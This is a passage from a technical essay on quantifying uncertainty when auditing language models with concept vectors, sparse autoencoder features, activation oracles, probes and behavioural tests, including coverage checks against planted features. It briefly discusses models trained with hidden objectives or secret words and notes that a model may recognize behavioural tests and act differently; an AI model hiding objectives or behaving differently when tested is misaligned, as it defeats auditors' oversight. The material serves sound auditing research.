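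The interval from repeated runs accounts only for variation from the choice of random examples. If the auditor has 100 zebra images and the score is 0.7, the choice of zebra images adds a standard error of about 0.046, more than six times the 0.007 in the table. A claim about zebras in general requires resampling those images too.

### When the model does not encode the concept

TCAV produces a vector for any concept, even one that the model doesn't represent. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) proposed U-ACE, a method that accounts for this possibility. It needs only the concepts' names and a set of unlabelled images, called the probe data set.

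U-ACE relies on a second model, CLIP, which can measure how well an image matches a piece of text. For concept $k$ and image $\mathbf{x}$, CLIP gives a cosine similarity, $\cos\theta_k$. U-ACE then looks for a direction in the audited model whose activity across the probe images follows the same pattern as CLIP's. The cosine similarity between the two patterns, at the best direction it can find, is $\cos\alpha_k$. If the audited model represents the concept well, $\cos\alpha_k$ is close to 1. The method assumes that the concept's true activation lies between $\cos(\theta_k + \alpha_k)$ and $\cos(\theta_k - \alpha_k)$, which gives an estimate $m_k$ with an error $s_k$:

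$$m_k = \cos\theta_k \cos\alpha_k, \qquad s_k = \sin\theta_k \sin\alpha_k$$

If CLIP's similarity is 0.3, the activation is 0.30 ± 0.13 when $\cos\alpha_k = 0.99$ and 0.06 ± 0.93 when $\cos\alpha_k = 0.2$. From the second error bar, the auditor can see that the model provides almost no information about this concept.

Piratla and colleagues also estimated the concept vector many times and measured the spread, but found the spread a poor guide to uncertainty. Close agreement between the estimates could mislead an auditor when the vector doesn't track the concept.

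U-ACE estimates each concept's importance with a linear regression that predicts the model's class scores from the concept activations. It assumes in advance that each concept's weight is near zero, and this assumption is stronger for concepts with larger errors. This matters most when the list of concepts is long. If each of 50 irrelevant concepts independently had a 5 percent chance of outscoring the relevant one, the relevant concept would come first only about 8 percent of the time. Piratla and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the probability of the relevant concept coming first falls exponentially with the number of concepts for ordinary regression, while U-ACE still gives the irrelevant ones a weight of zero.

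In the regression, a large error in a concept's activation pulls the concept's weight towards zero and narrows the interval around the weight, which can make an uncertain estimate look precise. A narrow interval near zero is reasonable if the model doesn't encode the concept, but misleading if the probe images didn't show it. An auditor should therefore report the activation error $s_k$ alongside the weight. The method also depends on how well CLIP represents the concept, and auditing a language model would require a comparable text model.

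### A narrow interval around the wrong direction

Critics argue that CAVs have bigger problems than the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found in 2023 that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different probe data sets. They also cite Nicolson and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that CAVs are inconsistent across layers, mix related concepts, and depend on where in an image the concept appears. Piratla and colleagues found that explanations of the same model changed with the probe data set and the list of concepts.

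The variance theorem is consistent with this because it holds the concept examples fixed. Its limit $\boldsymbol{\beta}_\infty$ is the direction for those particular examples, not the true direction of the concept. The equations for the limit depend on the concept examples only through their number and average activation. Anything that shifts the average therefore shifts the CAV, and adding more random examples won't correct the shift.

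Suppose an auditor defines deception with 50 passages from novels in which characters lie, and uses ordinary web text as the random examples. The classifier may separate fiction from non-fiction as much as deception from honesty. With 10,000 random examples, the CAV would hardly vary and the t-test could be highly significant, but the vector would still point partly towards fiction.

Even without such a bias, the concept examples can contribute most of the variance. If the auditor also treats them as a random sample, the variance of the difference of means becomes

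$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_x)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the concept activations. With 50 concept examples and 2,000 random ones, the first term is 40 times the second if both groups are equally spread out. Concept examples are probably less varied than random ones, which would lower the ratio. Wenkmann and Garreau's own experiments support the general point, since CAVs became more stable as they added concept examples.

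Defenders of CAVs can reply that a different set of examples may define a different concept. Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to changes that should not affect the result, such as a new random seed. Replacing striped fabrics with striped animals is arguably not such a change, so there is no reason to expect the same vector. This defence is fair, but it limits what an auditor can claim. An auditor who builds a CAV from examples of fictional lies can use it to support a claim about fictional lies, but calling the vector "the deception direction" goes beyond the evidence.

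Measuring the sampling error is worthwhile even if other errors are larger. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether two probe data sets give different results because the data sets differ or because of the random examples.

The most useful response is to include the disputed choices in the interval. The auditor can collect several sets of concept examples from separate sources, such as novels, business emails and court records, and calculate a score for each with its own sampling error. If the scores are 0.82, 0.61 and 0.74, each give or take 0.02, the auditor should report a range from 0.61 to 0.82. Three sets are too few for a calibrated 95% interval, but the range shows how much the score varies between sources. The auditor can also test whether a CAV from one source separates deceptive from honest text in another, since a vector that mostly detects fiction should fail on emails.

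Vectors from different layers belong to different spaces, so comparing their directions makes little sense, but the auditor can compare their TCAV scores. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last layer for ICE because the class score there is a linear function of the concepts, so each concept has a single fixed weight. Fel and colleagues warn that late layers can merge distinct concepts, and they split unclear concepts by returning to an earlier layer. Both arguments are reasonable, so an auditor should choose the layer before seeing the scores, or report the scores for every layer examined.

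## Uncertainty in a feature's label and in its effect on the model

A feature can recur in every training run and still have the wrong name or no influence on what the model does. PMF users can also misname a factor, but when they call one "soil" because of its silicon, the interval on the silicon shows how reliable the name is. No single entry of a feature's direction indicates what the feature represents in this way, so its name has to come from the texts on which it is active.

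Two rates can measure how well a label fits a feature. Precision is the share of the feature's active texts that contain the labelled concept. Sensitivity is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the feature. Both are proportions, so standard confidence intervals for proportions apply. If 47 of 50 randomly chosen active texts fit the label "security bypass", the estimated precision is 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 83 to 99 percent.

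That interval doesn't rule out a rival label such as "administrator command", which might fit 49 of the same 50 texts. To choose between the two, an auditor needs texts that fit only one of them, such as routine administration that bypasses nothing. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a real example of this problem, showing that in the settings it covers, SAEs can favour simple cues that merely occur alongside reasoning.

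### How a language model labels a feature

Nobody can read examples for a million features, so researchers have language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the SAE on about 10 million tokens and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked, and ask for a brief description.
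3. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, and test how well it predicts the feature's activity on other excerpts.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. In detection, it predicts only whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

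The label depends on which excerpts the explainer is shown. An explainer shown only the strongest activations tends to write a specific label that fails on weaker ones, while one shown excerpts from the whole range can write a label that is too vague. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) also describes automatic explanations as overly broad.

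A label can get a good detection score and still be far too broad, because the test usually contains as many active excerpts as inactive ones. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of a million texts, and the scorer classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. It then judges that the label fits 90 of the active texts and 99,990 of the inactive ones, so the feature is active on only about one in 1,100 of the texts judged to fit. Inactive texts that closely resemble the active ones make a harder test than random inactive texts.

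Features of SAEs trained on random models also get plausible labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that these SAEs often get automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models.

### How much the scores depend on the pipeline

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

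$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. An ICC of 1 means that each feature's score is the same in every repetition, and van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives their results for Pythia. Purity, the fourth score, measures whether a feature is strongly active only for the labelled concept.

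| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of active examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| The text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The explainer model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Drawing new examples from the same collection made most scores nearly useless for telling features apart. The choice of examples accounted for 59 percent of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. A low ICC across text collections is easier to explain, because a feature for program code may really behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text.

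Individual features' scores can be unstable even when the average is stable. The mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but for every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The explanations usually stayed similar in meaning when the scores changed, so comparing explanations doesn't reveal this instability.

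Small scoring samples may be part of the cause. If features truly differ in detection accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 around an average of 0.7, scoring each on 20 excerpts gives an ICC of about 0.49. With 200 excerpts it would be about 0.90. An auditor who relies on three features can score each one on several hundred excerpts. The sensible procedure is to repeat the whole labelling process with five or more fresh draws and report the range of scores for each feature. A small range would show that the scores repeat, which is all that van der Ben and colleagues measured, but not that the label is right.

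### Features that miss their own concept

Labels usually come from texts that activate the feature, and an auditor can't learn anything from these about the texts the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure sensitivity without using a label in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate the feature, ask for ten new texts of the same kind, and count how many activate it.

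In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. People judged 79 percent of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine texts that did activate it. The failures therefore come mostly from the features rather than from bad imitations.

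Ten texts give only a rough estimate of any one feature's sensitivity. A feature that activates on five of ten has a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.81. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would score 0.5 or less by chance, so some of the 82 may have a higher true sensitivity than their scores suggest, though chance can't plausibly explain the 23.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. An auditor who chooses a large dictionary to catch rare concepts will therefore tend to get features that miss more instances. Tian and colleagues could not check the rarest features, because their method needed 15 active examples of each feature from 2 million tokens.

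Low sensitivity matters most when an auditor reports that a feature did not activate. Suppose a transcript has a 50 percent chance of containing a security bypass before the auditor checks the feature. If the feature has a sensitivity of 0.5 and almost never activates without a bypass, finding it inactive lowers that chance only to 33 percent.

### Confidence in written descriptions of activations

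Instead of using a dictionary, auditors can ask a language model what an activation contains. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer such questions, much like Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, give any usable sign of when their answers are right.

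Torrielli and colleagues examined models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. Each oracle received only the activations and had to name the word, which was one of 20. They ran 6,000 samples for each method and oracle, and measured calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) and the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

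| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring all 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

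The confidence score an oracle writes is not a useful guide to whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers is a much better guide, and five secret words with known answers are enough to tune the sampling.

Scoring a list of candidates is the best method, but it always picks something from the list, so a high confidence is meaningless if the right answer is missing. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no such list and has to use the free-text methods to decide which answers to check first. Torrielli and colleagues haven't shown that the calibration carries over from secret words to motives or intentions, where "correct" is much harder to define.

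### Ablation and steering

Auditors usually intervene on a feature by ablation or steering. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution $z_k\mathbf{w}_k$ from the activation and leaves everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. This tests whether the model depended on the feature in that situation. Steering adds a multiple of $\mathbf{w}_k$ to the activation to test whether moving it in that direction changes the output.

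Correlation is a poor guide to either a feature's label or its effect on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example with two activation values that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. The first value predicts the output perfectly, but changing it doesn't change the output. More data of the same kind can't reveal this, because the two values would still be equal in every sample.

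A gradient can reveal it. If $F(\mathbf{h})$ is the output of interest and $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$ is the change the auditor makes to the activation, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{h})^\top \nabla F(\mathbf{h})\right]$$

The gradient attributions that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview are estimates of this kind. Guo and colleagues tested the approximation on four language models. When ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a regression on the feature's activity. The comparison puts the regression at some disadvantage. It used only the last token, so it often predicted no effect, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong. Regressions that averaged over all tokens still overestimated the effects.

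One prompt given to Gemma-2-9B was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure ranked the model's features by importance for this prompt. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

The approximation holds only for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a feature's maximum activity, the approximation was off by more than half for most features. An auditor can use gradients to decide which features to test, but should then make the actual change and measure the effect.

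A clear label is also a poor guide to a feature's effect. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their label scores with how well their features steered text. The rank correlation was 0.298, which means the SAE with better labels also steered better in only about 65 percent of pairs of SAEs. The correlation vanished after they selected the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions.

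Some features with poor labels have effects that are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, though its detection score was only 0.6. Discarding badly labelled features before testing their effects could therefore remove some that matter.

Ablation results can also mislead. Removing a feature may have no effect because other features carry the same information, or a large effect only because the feature was cancelling out its neighbours. Controls help with a different problem: removing any strongly active feature disturbs the model to some degree. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares each feature with three others that are active about as often and as strongly, and evaluates features on data not used to select them.

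### Testing thousands of features

An auditor who tests 10,000 features that have no effect on the model, each at the 5% level, should expect about 500 false positives. Suppose the dictionary also contains 100 features with real effects and the test detects 80 of them. The auditor then has a list of about 580 features, about 86% of them false positives.

One remedy is to limit the chance of even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 10,100 features would need a p-value below about 0.000005. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of 24,576 GPT-2 features, uses Holm's slightly more powerful version because a person then interprets every significant feature.

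The other remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k\alpha}{m}$$

The procedure then accepts the first $k$ features. Accepting 80 features would require p-values below about 0.0004, a far less strict threshold than Bonferroni's. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses this procedure with a limit of 0.001 on the false discovery rate. However, the procedure's standard guarantee covers only some forms of dependence between tests, and SAE features depend on one another in complicated ways.

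*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) avoids that restriction and also lets the auditor stop at any time. The method resembles betting. In a simple version, the auditor starts with one unit of capital for each feature and, before each prompt, stakes 20 percent of it on the ablation lowering the model's score. If the feature does nothing, wins and losses are equally likely, and the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore stop whenever the results look convincing.

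With $K$ candidate features, the procedure accepts the top $k$ if each has a capital of at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

With 89 candidates and a false discovery rate of 5 percent, a feature selected alone needs a capital of 1,780, while six selected together need about 297 each. If ablating a feature lowers the score on 90 percent of prompts, its capital would typically reach 1,780 after about 53 prompts. At 60 percent, it would take about 370 prompts. With 10,000 candidates, these prompt counts rise only to about 86 and 610.

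Khera tested 89 candidates in GPT-2 on a task that requires working out which of two people receives something. The procedure kept six, and five of them have published interpretations that fit the task. In ten simulation runs with known answers, the procedure produced no false discoveries.

Knockoffs, a rival method, compare each feature with an artificial copy that has the same correlations but no further information about the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) reports that knockoffs kept 129 of 512 features for sentiment, with a false discovery rate of at most 10 percent. On Khera's data, they kept none. The tasks differ, and Khera's knockoffs assumed a normal distribution, which fits sparse activations poorly. Knockoffs also test only whether a feature predicts the outcome, not whether it affects the model.

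Passing such a test shows that an effect probably isn't zero, not that it is large. With enough prompts, even a trivial effect will pass. An auditor should therefore report the size of the effect with an interval, for which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides the tools. For a score between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of prompts $n$, a 95% interval has a half-width of at most $\varepsilon$ if

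$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

An interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 independent prompts. If the auditor wants to check the results continually, Asiaee's simplest method needs about 4,200, but a betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer in his experiments. The interval applies only to the stated kinds of prompts and interventions. An effect measured on invented coding tasks may be quite different in real ones.

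### Why a benchmark score is not enough

An SAE with a good overall benchmark score may still need all of this testing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, by repeating them with different seeds, following SAEs through training, and using artificial activations with 16,384 known features.

Two tests based on ablation did badly. Spurious correlation removal measures how well ablating features removes a bias from a classifier. At its usual setting, it scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. When 500 features were ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablation damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its usual setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with dictionary quality.

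The best test trains small classifiers on SAE features for 113 data sets. Its score varied by only 0.2 percent between seeds, but it still separated similar SAEs poorly. The automatic labelling score varied by 0.5 percent. These results agree with van der Ben and colleagues' finding that averages are stable while the scores of individual features are not. An auditor can use a benchmark to help reject a bad SAE, but not to support a claim about one feature.

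### Whether to use probes or behavioural tests instead

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods on a safety-relevant task, and it gave SAE research a lower priority. According to Chanin's summary of the evidence, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data, and steering with SAE features worked less well than prompting or adding a difference-of-means vector.

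Probes also make the uncertainty easier to state. A supervised probe is a classifier like the one behind a CAV, so its label comes from the examples and needs no explainer. Logistic regression with a standard penalty has one best solution, so the seed hardly matters. If a probe for security bypasses is right on 460 of 500 new transcripts, its accuracy is 92 percent, with an interval of about 90 to 94. SAE features can't contain more information than the activations the encoder computes them from, but they can be easier to read.

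A behavioural test is even more direct, because it doesn't require a theory of the model's internal workings. The auditor gives the model 1,000 chances to delete files without permission and counts how often it does.

Neither probes nor behavioural tests replace a search for the unexpected. *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) argues for using SAEs in that search. An auditor can't train a probe for a motive that nobody has thought of. Probes can also learn the wrong concept, just as a concept vector for deception can learn to recognize fiction, and an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Behavioural tests can mislead if the model recognizes them as tests, and they don't explain why the model acted as it did.

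As of late 2026, the evidence favours probes for concepts an auditor can name and illustrate. SAEs are plausibly useful for discovering concepts, but this use is less well tested, and researchers don't yet seem to have compared the two approaches in a complete audit. An auditor can reasonably use an SAE to find a candidate concept, then collect fresh examples of it and train a probe on the raw activations. If the probe does at least as well as the SAE feature, the auditor can use the probe to support the claim that the concept is present, and interventions and behavioural tests to support the claim about what the model does.

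## Checking whether the intervals contain the truth

An auditor can check how often intervals contain the true value only when that value is known, and it isn't known for the features of a real language model. Air-pollution scientists have the same problem, since nobody can look up how much lead a city's traffic emits. They tested their intervals on simulated air-pollution data, where the true values were known.

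### Coverage of the PMF intervals

Paatero and colleagues took four factors from an earlier analysis of particles in Phoenix (coal combustion, soil, copper smelting and sea salt) and treated them as the truth. With 16 species, that gave 64 profile values to check. They generated samples from these factors, added random errors and fitted PMF with the right number of factors and the correct uncertainties. Every error was about 5 percent in one version, while the other used a more realistic range, from 5 percent for sulfur to 125 percent for nickel. The table shows how many intervals contained the true value, with two data sets for each setting.

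| Samples | Errors | Bootstrap | Displacement | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Small | 77%, 73% | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| 50 | Realistic | 78%, 81% | 95%, 100% | 97%, 98% |
| 261 | Small | 75%, 56% | 95%, 94% | 98%, 97% |
| 261 | Realistic | 75%, 59% | 92%, 89% | 91%, 83% |

The bootstrap intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so about 90 percent of them should have contained the truth, but only 56 to 81 percent did. For the displacement intervals, the figure was 89 to 100 percent, and for the combined method, 83 to 100 percent. Narrow intervals don't fully explain the bootstrap's misses. In half of the data sets, the typical bootstrap interval was longer relative to its midpoint than the displacement interval, yet the bootstrap missed more often.

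Intervals can have good average coverage and still miss the most important values. The copper factor is named for its copper content, which had a true value of 0.0025 micrograms. With 50 samples and realistic errors, all three intervals ended below that value, the displacement interval at 0.0022, the bootstrap interval at 0.0021 and the combined interval at 0.0023.

Coverage also fell as the data sets got larger, by an average of about 6 percentage points for displacement and the combined method and 11 for the bootstrap. Paatero and colleagues had expected shorter intervals but not lower coverage. They call the cause unclear, but tentatively suggest that small data sets contain few of the zero contributions that block rotation, so some intervals become too long and contain the true value too often. If so, the lower coverage figures are more realistic.

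A constant bias would have the same effect. If an estimate from 50 samples is biased by one standard error, a 90% interval contains the truth about 74% of the time. With 261 samples, the standard error is 2.3 times smaller, so the same bias lowers coverage to 26%. SAE training sets are so large that even a slight bias could put the truth outside nearly every interval that reflects only the choice of text.

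In a third version, Paatero and colleagues fitted five factors to the four sources and misstated the uncertainties. With 50 samples, every factor except copper took part in swaps at the smallest displacement limit. The swaps disappeared when they fitted four factors. Because the diagnostics had already revealed the problem, they left this version out of the coverage figures. That was reasonable, but it means they give coverage figures only for models of the right form, and none for models with substantial modelling error. They recommend repeating the whole exercise for each new kind of data.

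### Small spread, large bias

Those figures are for factor profiles. The EPA methods don't give intervals for a factor's contribution to a single sample, which is the equivalent of a feature's activity at one point in a transcript.

In *Assessing positive matrix factorization model fit*, Hemann, Brinkman and colleagues (2009) simulated a year of Denver air samples, with 39 species from nine known sources, and refitted PMF to 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Some of the estimated daily contributions hardly changed between resamples but were still far from the truth. Four of the nine factors followed the timing of the real source but had a large bias. Three others got the timing wrong as well, and their real sources tended to rise and fall together.

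Resampling measures how much an estimate varies around its own average. An error that every refit shares doesn't show up in that variation.

An analyst who chose the most stable solution by matching rate alone would have wrongly picked eight factors over nine. With nine factors, Hemann and colleagues could not match the factors uniquely in 263 of the 1,000 resamples. With eight, they failed in only 45, because PMF merged meat cooking with natural gas. They also excluded the unmatched refits from their results, so the reported spread leaves out the least stable solutions. They simulated only one city and warn that their findings probably depend on the data.

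### Tests with a known answer

An auditor can get known answers in several ways, and each suits different claims.

| Test | What it can calibrate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations with planted features | Existence and activity | Real features resemble the planted ones |
| A model trained to have a known property | Label and effect | The model represents the property as it would a natural one |
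| New runs and prompts for the real model | Reappearance rate and effect | They resemble the runs and prompts in the audit |
| A randomly initialized model | False positives for existence | It differs from the real model only in having learned nothing |
| An SAE with random directions | False positives for existence | Real but spurious features score like random ones |

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides the largest planted benchmark, with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Some features also tend to occur together, and some are nearly a thousand times rarer than others.

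Because the researchers know when each planted feature is active, they can score every SAE feature as a detector of the planted feature closest to it. The best type of SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 (F1 is a 0-to-1 score that combines precision and sensitivity). Supervised probes reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. So even when every concept is a single direction, SAE features are noticeably inaccurate at detecting when a concept is present.

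Such errors can make a narrow interval miss the true value. Suppose a planted concept occurs in 12 percent of transcripts, and the matching feature has a precision of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.8. The feature will be active in about 10.7 percent of transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from about 8.8 to 12.6 percent, which includes the true 12 percent. With 100,000, it narrows to about 10.5 to 10.9 percent and no longer includes it.

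In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and three other types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common features. An auditor therefore has to calibrate the same type of SAE that the audit uses, and include rare planted features if the audit concerns rare behaviour.

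Neither benchmark tests intervals, but an auditor could use either one to test them. On SynthSAEBench, training one SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100. At that rate, training ten SAEs on each of 20 planted data sets would take about 50 to 67 hours.

Planted activations can't calibrate the other two claims because, as Chanin points out, scoring a label requires real text and testing a causal edit requires a real model. Chanin's controls are still useful for any planted test. A sound procedure should pass a perfect SAE built from the true directions and fail an SAE whose decoder directions have been shuffled. A third control uses planted features that are probably too rare for the dictionary to include. If a procedure reports narrow intervals for those features, there is little reason to trust its other intervals.

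### Models with a known property

An auditor can calibrate labels using models trained to pursue a hidden objective or, as in the activation-oracle experiments, to hint at a secret word. The trainer knows what the model does and when it should do it, but not which direction in the activations is responsible. The auditor can therefore use these models to check whether a label names the right property, but not whether a reported direction is correct.

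Each trained model counts as one case, however many prompts the auditor runs on it. If an auditor states 80 percent confidence in each of 50 findings, one per model, about 40 should be right. The main risk is that deliberately trained properties may be easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

Intervals for effects are easier to check because the auditor can get the true value from the real model. For a fixed intervention and kind of prompt, the auditor can measure the average effect on 20,000 prompts, draw many sets of 200 from that pool, compute an interval from each set, and count how many of the intervals contain the pool's average.

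The same idea works for reappearance rates. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, so an auditor could take one as the reference, compute intervals from ten others and compare them with the rates in the remaining 85. Those rates are uncertain by up to about 11 percentage points, which is small compared with the width of most ten-run intervals. Good coverage would show that the intervals predict how often features reappear in new training runs, but not that the features are right.

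### Random models and random dictionaries

A randomly initialized model can serve as a control, because its features can get good labels even though they reflect only the text, the architecture or the SAE itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that label scores overlapped for the trained and randomized versions of its largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual embedding, and label scores fell close to chance.

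Feature labels in a random model can be correct. A random network still preserves some of the structure in the text, so it can have a feature that activates on the word "password". The random-model control tests whether a feature reflects something the model learned.

One measurement did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In later layers of the trained models, features were active on a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they were still active on only one or a few. A "security bypass" feature that is active across many wordings is therefore better evidence of learning than one active on a single word.

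The gap in label scores was also larger in small models. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess models did find clear differences between trained and random versions. An auditor should therefore run this control on the architecture being audited.

The auditor applies the whole procedure to the random copy and counts how many features pass. If 60 of 200 features pass in the real model and 8 of 200 pass in the random one, about 13 percent of the real model's passing features may be of a kind that requires no learning.

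Korznikov and colleagues tried the opposite control, keeping the real model and randomizing the SAE. They fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. On Gemma-2-2B, one such SAE reached an accuracy of 0.70 at identifying a concept from a single feature, the same as a fully trained SAE. In a less strict version, they let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or above. That version scored 0.88 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for full training, and did at least as well as full training at causal editing.

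The softer version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and turning that direction 37 degrees toward the feature raises the cosine to about 0.67. These SAEs could therefore learn directions that almost count as matches for real features. The fully fixed version is a cleaner control, and it did worse than a fully trained SAE on two other tests, explaining 58 percent of the variance compared with 85 percent, and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

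Checking recurrence would identify the fully fixed dictionaries, because their features would have reappearance rates near zero no matter how good their labels were. An auditor can avoid this kind of false positive by requiring both a good label and a high reappearance rate.

### Running a coverage test

With planted cases available, the test itself is simple:

1. State what the interval is for, such as the direction of a feature or the share of transcripts in which a concept occurs, and at what level.
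2. Generate many planted cases with about as many dimensions, tokens and rare features as in the audit.
3. Run the full procedure on each case, including the step that selects which features to report.
4. Count a hit when the interval contains the planted value, and a miss when it doesn't or when the feature has disappeared.
5. Compare the share of hits with the stated level.
6. If it is too low, widen the intervals and test again on new cases.

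Disappeared features should count as misses. Both PMF studies excluded the refits they could not match, which can make a method look better than it is. If the audit reports a subspace, the auditor should score the subspace, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs can recover a planted plane without recovering the individual features in it.

A test on few intervals gives only a rough estimate of their coverage. If 41 of 50 intervals contain the truth (82 percent), the exact 95% confidence interval for the real coverage runs from 69 to 91 percent. This is strong evidence against a stated level of 95%, because intervals with that coverage would do this badly less than once in a thousand tests. The evidence against a stated level of 90% is weak, because a result this bad would then occur about 6 percent of the time. With 410 of 500, the confidence interval narrows to about 78 to 85 percent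 and rules out both stated levels. Even if all 50 of 50 intervals contain the truth, the test shows only that coverage is at least 93 percent.

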